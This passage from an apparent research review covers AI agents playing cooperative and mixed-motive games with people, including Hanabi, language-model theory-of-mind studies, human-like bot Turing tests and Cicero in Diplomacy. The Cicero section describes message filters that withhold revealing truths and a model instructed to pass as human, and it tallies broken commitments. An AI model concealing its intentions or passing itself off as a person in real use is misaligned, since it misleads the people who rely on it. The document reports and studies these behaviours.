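The Hanabi benchmark described earlier allows a rough comparison in a game of intermediate size. With two players, an agent trained as a best response to an imitation model easily beat one trained with a population of self-play agents, even though the first agent used fewer than 2,000 human games. But off-belief learning beat both, so limiting which conventions can arise may work better than trying to cover them all. In Diplomacy, the agents that have done well with people have all used human games.

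### Does the agent work out what its partner wants?

An agent with a good general model of how people play can fit in with them without inferring anything about a particular person, including their intentions. Diplodocus assumes the same mixture of types for every player and doesn't revise it as the game goes on. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues gave their agent a single model of its partner during play so that it would not have to estimate the partner's skill, and they left adaptation to individuals for later work.

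It's harder to tell whether agents that practise with varied partners infer a partner's intentions, because many of them have a memory they could use to learn about that partner. The agent trained with hidden rewards sometimes added tomatoes to a pot that already held tomatoes, which the agents it was compared with never did. It could have chosen what to add from the pot's contents alone, so although this behaviour fits the person's preference, it doesn't show that the agent inferred that preference.

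A better test is whether an agent acts differently in the same visible situation depending on what its partner did before. Zhang and colleagues found that when their agent held an onion in one kitchen, it tended to put it in the nearest pot if its partner was fully trained, but to walk to another pot and complete a soup there if its partner was less trained. They could also estimate the partner's level of training from the activity of the agent's network, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. When the partners were people, these estimates loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

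The agent had therefore learned something about who it was playing with. It also predicted people's next movements better than chance, but Zhang and colleagues found that its network represented a partner's general skill rather than their specific intentions. Knowing that a partner is a beginner helps an agent decide how much of the work to leave to them, but it doesn't help the agent work out whether they are walking towards the onions or the plates.

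## Whether language models infer what other players want and believe

Language models learn mainly from human-written text, so they pick up many human conventions before they play any game. One of these is English, which Bakhtin and colleagues chose as their example of a convention that self-play would almost certainly never find.

Language models reproduce some human habits when they play games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably adjusted models reproduced the overall pattern of human cooperation in game-theory experiments, without instructions to act as particular kinds of people. But a model could match people's average rate of cooperation and still be unable to predict what a particular partner will do next. It could also learn many human conventions without identifying which one its partner is using. In the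 cat-and-dog game described earlier, for example, two models gave the light opposite meanings.

### Predicting, tracking beliefs and choosing

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about a character who holds a false belief. Language models can do as well as people on these tests, but *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that simple changes to the stories can make the models fail. Answering a question about a character is also easier than using the answer to choose a move.

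In a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, the seeker wins by picking the same side as the hider. Suppose the hider thinks there is a 70% chance that the seeker will look on the left, and so hides on the right with a probability of 80%. A seeker with full theory of mind would track the hider's belief, use it to predict that the hider is 80% likely to be on the right, and look there.

A seeker who put the chance of "right" at only 55% would make the same choice. So would one who had merely noticed that this hider often hides on the right. A good score therefore doesn't show that a player predicts accurately, and even accurate predictions don't show that it has worked out what the other player believes.

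### A correct prediction that GPT-4 did not use

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that could predict its partner's choices but did not act on the prediction. In one game, two players each choose between football and ballet in each of ten rounds. If they choose the same thing, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People often take turns getting their favourite.

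GPT-4 played with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the players matched in only half the rounds. It earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by matching its partner every time. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When it observed the same game instead of playing, its predictions were correct from round 3.

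The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5, and the players' moves matched in 80% of rounds.

The prompt also helped when GPT-4 played with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play ten rounds each of the football-and-ballet game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, either with ordinary GPT-4 or with a version prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In the football-and-ballet game, people coordinated more often and scored more with the prompted version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. There, the prompt slightly increased joint cooperation but made no difference to people's scores. People were also more likely to think the prompted version was human.

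GPT-4's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to interpret. After a single betrayal, it never cooperated again, even with a partner that cooperated in every later round. A failure to recognise that the partner had changed could explain this, but GPT-4 also betrayed the partner in every round when told in advance that the partner would betray it once and otherwise cooperate. Doing so earned it the most points. When told that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a betrayal. GPT-4's choices therefore depended on its goal as well as its ability to predict the other player.

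### GPT-5, older models and people

Sohail and colleagues tested newer models on a larger scale, with 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a few models) and 251 people. Their first game was the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Every model agent and person played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee shirked and allowed for how the employee would react to the program's past choices.

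The table gives the average payoff per round. "Predict first" is the prompt that Akata and colleagues used.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, the three older models earned much less than people, while GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 also did about as well as people when given the other prompt. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with that prompt because the model already reasons before it answers.

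The prompt raised every older model's payoff, but better prediction can't be the whole reason. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned far more with the prompt than without it. Without the prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, compared with 34% for people, and an employer that tracks shirking can easily catch someone who almost always shirks. Some of the gain may have come from the models varying their choices more. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more on average.

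The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs with three depths of reasoning, for 40 rounds each. A player who chose each option a third of the time would break even on average against all three, so anyone who does reliably better must have found a pattern in the opponent's play. Sohail and colleagues tested only DeepSeek and GPT-5 in this game.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points a round with each extra level of opponent depth, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict first reduced its decline but did not improve its overall score.

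The researchers fitted a statistical model to the players' choices to estimate how deeply each player was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 usually reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, whatever the opponent's depth. This is the right response, but people did it clearly only against the simplest program. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had compared six language models with people and found the models slower to adapt in rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so GPT-5's result looks like progress. Model size may also matter. *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) found that larger models were better at tracking opponents' future moves in a repeated number-guessing game.

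The contest was not quite even, though, because GPT-5 had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had no record and only three seconds to choose. The evidence that GPT-5 won by adjusting its depth of reasoning is also indirect. Within each group, players who more often reasoned at the right depth did not score significantly higher, and a fitted model describes a player's choices without showing how the player reached them.

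### Using a belief and working it out

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured belief inference more directly. They had language models play hide-and-seek with two options against programs that keep an explicit estimate of what the other player will do, so they could compare a model's account of its opponent's belief with the program's actual estimate.

Researchers showed GPT-5.4 records of matches and asked it about the next round. In one test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate the opponent's belief itself, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual belief. Shuffling the beliefs among the decisions didn't help in the same way, so GPT-5.4 was using the content of the belief.

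In a separate set of 24 matches, GPT-5.4's estimates of its opponent's belief were typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 if it had always answered 50%. Asking it for the belief as well as the opponent's next action did not reliably improve its prediction of the action.

The records covered at most nine completed rounds, but they evidently contained information that GPT-5.4 didn't use. A small model that Xie and colleagues had trained on other matches predicted the opponent's actions from the same records with a typical error of 14 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4, though the small model's training gave it an advantage. GPT-5.4 could do the arithmetic needed for such predictions. When the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules for updating its beliefs, it calculated the probability of the next action almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases.

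Better play did not require better knowledge of the opponent's beliefs. Xie and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good replies to its opponents. The model then scored higher, as both seeker and hider, against the most sophisticated program it had trained with. But its reports of opponents' beliefs were still less accurate than if it had always answered 50%.

At first sight, these results conflict with GPT-5's success in rock-paper-scissors, but the two studies measured different things.

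| | Sohail and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced model tested | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Games | Inspection game, rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek with two options |
| Evidence about beliefs | A statistical model fitted to the player's choices | The player's own reports, checked against the opponent's true belief |
| What the model saw | The last 10 rounds of a game it was playing | Up to 9 rounds of a recorded match |
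| Human players | 251 | None |

GPT-5 could have beaten the rock-paper-scissors programs by spotting patterns in their choices, without representing what they expected it to do, and its choices would still look like those of a player reasoning one level deeper. GPT-5.4 might also track an opponent better than its reports suggest, since a player can respond well to an opponent without being able to quantify the opponent's beliefs. The two results are compatible if language models have become good at adapting to an opponent but remain unreliable at inferring the beliefs behind its moves.

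Xie and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 play live matches, but with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When it played the hider against the most sophisticated program, asking it to describe the opponent's strategy and predict the next action before choosing raised its score by 9 points per 50-round match. As the seeker, it gained 1.7 points, which could have been chance. Xie and colleagues suggest that future tests use games in which tracking beliefs and reacting to patterns lead to different moves. Neither study tested a model newer than GPT-5.4. Later models may do better, though GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.2 in the cat-and-dog game.

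### Written notes about poker opponents

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play poker, three at a table, for up to 100 hands a session. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. In these notes, they soon described their opponents, then predicted what they would do ("folds to aggression on the turn"), and sometimes guessed what an opponent thought of them. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the notes on a theory-of-mind scale, and GPT-4o gave the same rating to about 80% of a sample. Agents with notes reached the upper levels of the scale, while agents without them stayed at zero.

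That difference is weak evidence of what the agents without notes could infer, because the ratings were based on the notes and these agents were forbidden to write any. The descriptions were also not very accurate. Only 55.4% of 56 labels matched the direction in which the opponent's play differed from other players', a result chance could explain. Stronger labels did tend to describe opponents who differed more. But every player was a copy of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

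The notes do seem to have affected play. Agents that kept them followed a cautious standard strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents that had the same poker advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret this difference as an attempt to exploit particular opponents. The study had no human players, so it doesn't show whether Claude's notes would describe people any better.

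### Expecting people to be too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with a large set of real human decisions. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. Their predictions were closer to how people expect others to behave, perhaps because the models learned from text in which people explain each other's behavior. Baker and colleagues suspected that human observers have the same bias.

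The bias matters in the guessing game described earlier, where the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average guess. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) described various groups of opponents to five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini) and asked each model to guess a number. The models generally guessed as though their opponents reasoned more deeply than the people in the original experiments had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* explains that models often lose by playing "too smart" for their opponents.

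However, none of the five models recognised that a player who chooses 0 can never lose when there are only two players. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

More capable models won't necessarily predict more human-like behaviour from other players. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs the advanced models often gave the rational answer. These were the models' own answers, and a model that reasons well could still predict that a person won't. One way to test such predictions is to have models play against real human choices, as *BehaviorBench* (2026) does with recorded guessing games. It reports that most earlier studies had models play against other models.

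People can misjudge language models in the same direction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. But both models had chosen 50, so any lower number would have won.

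### Whether better theory-of-mind scores help people

Developers can improve a model's results on theory-of-mind stories with prompts or further training. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes the model more helpful in conversation. They used two training methods and two kinds of prompt, one that asked the model to think ahead and reflect and one that asked it to take the user's perspective. They applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B, and both kinds of prompt and one of the training methods to GPT-4o.

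The practical tasks were simulated conversations in which a user wanted help with school subjects, editing a document or writing code. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement, and one kind of training lowered Llama's accuracy on physics questions from 74.8% to 68.2%. A user with a physics question has usually said what they want, so the model may have little left to infer. In the football-and-ballet game, by contrast, GPT-4 had to anticipate its partner's next move to choose well.

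The methods helped more in conversations about emotional problems. On one set of counselling conversations, each prompt raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama also improved with the perspective-taking prompt, but both kinds of training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem of their choice, such as academic pressure or a job crisis. In each of three rounds, participants ranked replies from different versions of one model without knowing which version had written which reply. With GPT-4o, they ranked the plain version first 21.9% of the time and the version that thought ahead first 29.1% of the time, but the overall differences in ranking were not statistically significant for either model. The improvements may have been too small to notice, and participants also wanted different things from the conversation.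 People in the burger-making study felt that an agent with a theory-of-mind module understood them better, but they could see whether it took on the jobs they had left undone.

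## Tests of human-like play

Akata and colleagues found that people were more likely to take GPT-4 for a human player when it predicted their move before choosing its own. Seeming human to another player is only one meaning of human-like play. Researchers also compare an agent's behaviour with records of human games, compare its learning, timing and internal activity with a person's, and measure how well it plays alongside people. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another, and passing doesn't always make it a better teammate.

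### Passing for a person

The 2K BotPrize was a competition for programs that play Unreal Tournament 2004, a 3D video game in which players shoot at each other. In its first year, 2008, a judge played against a program and another person and tried to tell which was the person, who was simply trying to win. No program passed. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the contest, which Hingston ran and modelled on Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Hingston did not regard a pass as a sign of intelligence, because being intelligent is only one way of appearing human.

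The format later changed, and in the 2010 contest every human player was also a judge, as Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain in *Botprize 2010*. Players judged opponents by firing a special gun one way at those they thought were programs and another way at those they thought were people. In 2012 two programs each earned a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

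Tests of conversation have since produced a similar result. Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human-like persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A program can't resemble people more than people do, so if it scores higher than they do, it must fit the judges' idea of a person better.

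Both BotPrize winners passed as human without reasoning as people do. One winner, MirrorBot, imitated the behaviour of the players it met, according to the paper of the same name. Players may feel noticed when an opponent copies them, but a program can copy a movement without understanding its purpose. The other winner, UT^2, evolved through play. One of its designers explains in TechSpot's *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players* that a program that evolves only to win ends up with perfect aim, so they made UT^2's aim worse at long range and during fast movements.

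### Watching a character walk

Judging during a game also changes how people play, because some concentrate on judging and others on winning. Later studies therefore showed people videos. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to compare pairs of short clips from a combat game, each showing a character running across a large map to a target. When one clip showed a person's play and the other an agent's, judges usually identified the person.

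The study tested two agents trained by reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as its position and the distance to the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image of its surroundings. Judges identified the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one, so the hybrid was slightly easier to tell from a person. Yet when judges saw the two agents side by side, most thought the hybrid was more human-like. The results don't rank the agents consistently, though the difference between 84% and 77% may not mean much because different judges did the two comparisons with people.

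Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to do the judging. The best ones distinguished people from agents 85% of the time, but none could reliably predict which of the two agents people would find more human-like. The researchers advise against rewarding agents for fooling such a program, because the agents could learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of becoming more human-like.

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test with a third agent. They had noticed that the earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. To make the third agent, they modified the hybrid agent by adding a penalty for each of these habits and letting it turn by smaller angles. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so skill doesn't explain the differences below. Each judge saw six pairs of clips.

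| Agent compared with a person | Judges | Median share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid with the new penalties and finer turns | 92 | 50% |

An agent passed if the judges' median accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from 50%, which is what guessing would give. Only the third agent passed. But all 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so the result depends on a few clips, and judges might have identified the same agent from other clips.

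Judges most often mentioned how smooth the movement was, how well the character responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. They disagreed on what these cues meant. The more accurate judges tended to see smooth movement as human, while less accurate ones more often saw it as a sign of a machine. Experience with games made no difference to accuracy. Judges also interpreted the question differently. One objected that a real person would get hurt jumping from such a height, while another thought bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player.

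The third agent passed because its designers identified the behaviours that had made earlier agents recognisable as artificial and penalised them. Judges could not distinguish its walking from a person's in those clips. But the agent walked alone to a marked target, and the judges could not step into its path to see how it reacted, so the test provides almost no evidence of how it would share a corridor or a kitchen with people.

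Asking an agent's partners, instead of onlookers, whether it seems human would come closer to testing cooperation. But the agent could still seem human by hesitating or making an ordinary mistake, neither of which helps the team.

### Comparing styles of play

Move-matching accuracy, the usual measure in chess, compares single decisions. In a fast video game, two people may press different buttons while doing much the same thing, so researchers compare broader habits. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) does this with over 100,000 human games of Bleeding Edge, in which two teams of four fight over power cells.

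The researchers looked for moments when a player could do either of two things, such as attack or run away when an enemy in good health is nearby. They calculated how often each player chose each option and used the results to place players on a plot where those with similar habits are close together. They made similar comparisons between exploring the game's map and going straight for an objective, and between playing alone and playing with others.

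The agent was an imitation model trained on about 7,900 hours of human play. It predicted the player's next controller input from the last 128 screen images. All the people fled more often than they fought, but some fought much more than others. Almost every run of the agent showed the same strong tendency to flee. People playing one popular character cooperated with teammates about 56% of the time, while the agent played alone about 70% of the time.

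Human play varied more than the agent's partly because each point on the human map was a different person, while each point on the agent's map was one game by the same model. A single person playing 116 times would vary less than 123 different people. A person's style can also change with the character. Of 23 people who had often played two particular characters, 11 switched between a relatively aggressive and a relatively cautious style. The agent's tendency to play alone is harder to explain this way, because Sharma and colleagues found that people spent more time with teammates than alone whichever character they played.

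An agent could match these averages without playing as people do. If it followed the nearest teammate 56% of the time, it would match the human rate of team play, but it might stay close when nobody needed help and wander off during a fight. The convention gap, which Fukushima and colleagues measured in Hanabi, is a better comparison in this respect because it depends on whether a play succeeds after a particular hint.

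Similar habits don't guarantee that people will see an agent as human either. For the master's thesis *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (Delft, 2025), van Ham built a turn-based strategy game and scored players on aggression, resource management and exploration. Some agents developed human-like styles without human training data, but agents with more human-like styles weren't necessarily more believable to the people who played them. The human players paid more attention to whether an agent seemed intelligent and fair.

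A computer can also detect differences that people might miss. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, trained a network to tell people from programs in a tactical war game, using up to 250 successive states of each match. It correctly identified 81% of the human players, and 87% of the players it labelled human were human. One of the game's programs once won by shooting through its own soldier to hit the last enemy, which people rarely do.

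Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that the harder it is to build a human-like agent for a game, the easier it is to tell people and programs apart. In rock-paper-scissors, a program can get almost nothing wrong, so passing as human means little. Passing is more informative in a game with more freedom, but a detector may still rely on details that don't matter to a partner, such as how many grenades a player uses.

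### Learning, timing and brain activity

Two players can make the same moves for different reasons, so some researchers look for signs of how a player reaches a decision. The simplest sign is timing. In an early experiment that Hingston describes, eight judges watched recordings of people and programs playing the shooting game Quake. Decision time and aiming skill affected how human the programs seemed, while aggressiveness and the number of tactics did not, though the ratings varied too much for firm conclusions. But a programmer can imitate human timing by adding a delay. The chess model that learned to predict thinking times from players' clocks came close to the human average in time trouble, but this doesn't show that it used the time as people do.

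Human learning curves are harder for an AI to imitate. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 people who learned new video games while in a brain scanner. Each person played six games with nine levels each. Objects appeared as plain coloured squares, so players had to discover what was dangerous, what they could push and how to win.

The researchers gave the same games, described in text, to eight language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They compared these models with two agents trained by reinforcement learning and with EMPA, a program that works out a game's rules from a built-in set of possible rules. The middle column shows the distance, measured on a logarithmic scale, between each agent's distribution of steps to a first win and the human distribution, where 0 means identical. The last column shows how many steps it took to win the same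 level again.

| Player | Distance from people, first win | Median steps, later wins |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 32 |
| Language models | 0.28–0.65 | 45–88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| EfficientZero (learns to predict the game and plans ahead) | 3.22 | 40 |
| DDQN (learns the value of actions) | 3.07 | 189 |

The language models took about as long as people to win a level for the first time, while the reinforcement learning agents needed far more practice. People then needed few steps to win again, but the language models needed more. Some models repeated their winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one. This tendency was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. People solved 75% of levels and the best language model solved 65%, but the conditions differed. People moved on after 60 seconds, whereas the models had to win a level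 twice to advance.

To compare the models with the brain, Botos and colleagues gave each model what a person had seen at each moment and recorded the activity inside its network. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the person's brain scan from this activity, and tested it on parts of the scan not used for fitting. In visual areas, the correlation between prediction and scan was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models, and below 0.015 for the best reinforcement learning agent. Scans are noisy, and the language models' correlations are typical of such work.

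Botos and colleagues conclude that this match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game. It doesn't show that the models planned as people did, because the researchers recorded the models' internal activity before they had produced any reasoning or chosen a move. The predictions hardly changed when the researchers removed 90% of the earlier game history or added advice about how such games work. The model that best predicted brain activity also wasn't the one that learned most like people.

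*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) uses a similar method with Atari-style games, and tests whether prompting a model to focus on reasoning or on action changes how closely its representations match brain activity. Neither study had people play with a partner. A more relevant test of whether an agent infers intentions would be to scan people while they work out what a teammate wants, and check whether the agent's network distinguishes the same possibilities.

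### Playing with people or their stand-ins

Compatibility tests measure how well people perform with an agent, whether or not it plays like them. Even a good score with real people needs careful interpretation, because a strong agent may complete most of the task itself, or its partners may do most of the adapting, as some people did in Carroll and colleagues' smallest kitchen.

Researchers therefore also ask players what they thought of their partner. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played Hanabi with various agents and could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which uses no human games, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so people can value a teammate that never learned to imitate them.

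Ratings may also depend on what people believe about their partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent without knowing which was which. They found out after the games but before they answered the questions, so knowing this could affect their ratings but not how they played.

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built the AH2AC2 benchmark around human proxies. Proxies are good enough for comparing agents if the agents rank in the same order with proxies as with people. In Overcooked, both the proxy and the people scored higher with the human-aware agent than with the self-play agent, though the difference was smaller with people. In Hanabi, off-belief learning had the best two-player score with the AH2AC2 proxies, which fits the high ratings from the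 241 players. Hu, Wu and Foerster also report in *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* that the method improved play with a proxy and that many players found its agents more intuitive than earlier ones. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only a few methods, and the Hanabi comparison is between scores with proxies and opinions from people.

Proxies also differ from people in ways that could change how agents rank. Most don't learn during a game, so an agent gains no advantage with them by being easy to get used to. They don't lose patience or stop cooperating to see what the agent will do, as some of Carroll and colleagues' participants seem to have done. A single proxy trained on many people may lack the variety of a real group.

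The Bleeding Edge agent shows how a proxy could fail to learn teamwork. It learned from people who spent most of their time with teammates, yet it mostly played alone. A new agent that trained with such a proxy would get little practice at fighting beside someone. The Bleeding Edge agent was only a proof of concept, and its 128 images would cover about two seconds at the recordings' full frame rate, which may be too short to follow a teammate's plan. A better imitation model might cooperate more, but researchers would have to test this separately, because accurate predictions of the next action don't guarantee teamwork.

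### Which tests matter for cooperation

Rautureau (2026) argues in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents Beyond Behavioural Alignment* that tests of whether an agent's behaviour matches human behaviour rely on too narrow a definition of play and overlook its social, interactive and cognitive sides. The social side matters most for cooperation. The most direct test is to have an agent play with unfamiliar human partners for a shared score, and to compare it with agents of similar individual skill. If it does well, researchers can check whether it adapts to what each partner did earlier in the game.

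A partner's impression matters too, because people who find an agent confusing may misread its next move. The opinion of someone who has only watched a video of the agent is much weaker evidence. Comparing playing styles is more useful for checking a proxy than for choosing a teammate, since two good teammates often need to do different things.

### Should an agent copy human mistakes?

The case for human-like agents is strongest where people have to predict what the agents will do. Milani and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which other drivers must be able to interpret and anticipate. A person who sees an agent walk towards the plates can infer its goal only if it moves for roughly the reasons a person would. Human-like opponents can also be more enjoyable. In an experiment Hingston reports, players found programs trained on human games more human-like and more fun than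 standard scripted ones. Game developers could also use human-like agents to test a new level before people play it.

An agent doesn't have to resemble a person to be predictable. A cook that always announces its next task would be unusual but easy to work with. A human-like manner can also mislead people into assuming that the agent understands things it doesn't. Milani and colleagues wanted their agent to move convincingly, not to deceive players into thinking that a person controlled it.

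An agent meant to pass for a person has to make the right kind of mistakes. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that judges of Unreal Tournament programs quickly spotted those that got stuck on walls or kept repeating the same mistake. People usually learn from their mistakes. Removing a program's superhuman precision can also leave it too weak to be believable.

A practice partner or proxy should also make human mistakes, because an agent that never encounters them in training won't learn to respond to them. A teammate has less reason to make them. In the chess tag team, anticipating the weak partner's mistakes worked far better than imitating them.

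Copying people can still be a useful starting point. *Reinforcement Learning On Human Decision Models For Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes a Hanabi agent that first imitated human decisions, then tried variations and kept those that scored better with simulated people. The agent's final style complemented human play instead of reproducing it.

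## Negotiating and keeping agreements with people

Partners in Hanabi have no reason to mislead each other, because they share a score. In a mixed-motive game, a player may gain by breaking a promise, so the others have to judge whether the player will keep it. An honest player has to make its intentions clear enough for others to rely on them.

Suppose France offers to support an English attack in Diplomacy. England gains 3 points if it attacks with that support and loses 2 if it attacks without it. England should therefore attack only if 3p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the chance that France keeps its word, so p must exceed 40%. France's message helps only if it raises England's estimate of p, and England knows that France would send the same message if it were planning a betrayal.

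### How Cicero plans and talks

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game and negotiates in English. Its language model learned from about 40,000 online games in which players had exchanged almost 13 million messages. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes how the program works in four steps:

1. It uses the board and its conversations to make a first prediction of every player's orders.
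2. It refines the predictions by planning, then settles on an "intent", which consists of the orders it plans to give and the orders it hopes its partner will give.
3. Its language model writes several possible messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

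The planning in step 2 uses piKL, the method that weighs human habits against reward. Without it, Cicero would be too easy to fool. For example, a player could write that they were glad Cicero had agreed to leave Paris when it hadn't. People usually send such messages only after a real agreement, so a pure imitation model might move out. With planning, Cicero can calculate that leaving would be a blunder. Cicero judges other players' promises in much the same way. It considers what people usually do after sending such a message and whether breaking the promise would benefit them, rather than using a separate system to detect lies.

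In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees and promises to withdraw, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees on condition that France also gives up two exposed positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

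To learn to write messages that match a plan, the language model needed messages labelled with the plans behind them. Players' actual orders were unreliable labels, since people lie and change their minds. So Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second model on cases where players seemed truthful, and used it to infer the plan behind each message from the conversation up to that point. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

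Cicero normally describes the orders it intends to give that turn. It also proposes orders for its partner, choosing the ones that would help Cicero most from those the partner is likely to accept. Telling the truth can reveal too much, for example when Cicero is writing to a neighbour it plans to attack. One of the filters therefore estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour, and drops those that would leave Cicero worse off.

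### Tactics or talk?

Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The players did not know that Cicero was a program, though one mentioned a suspicion in a chat afterwards.

This result doesn't show how much the messages contributed. Diplodocus, which uses similar planning, had averaged 26–27% in a different tournament where players couldn't send messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication.

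Researchers first ran 180 games of Diplomacy with seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. These three wrote ordinary English in some games, sent only messages about moves in others, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Compared with random messages, the more effective of the other two kinds added about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. But copies of Cicero play alike, so messages may matter less between them than between players who have never met.

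The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Comparing Cicero with people who played the same country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, but as Italy the averages were close, at 4.1 for Cicero and 3.9 for people.

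Before each negotiation, every player recorded the orders they planned to give. If a player then switched to an order that someone had suggested, the researchers counted the suggestion as successful persuasion. If a player agreed to an order but did not give it, they counted a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages followed by a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
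|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

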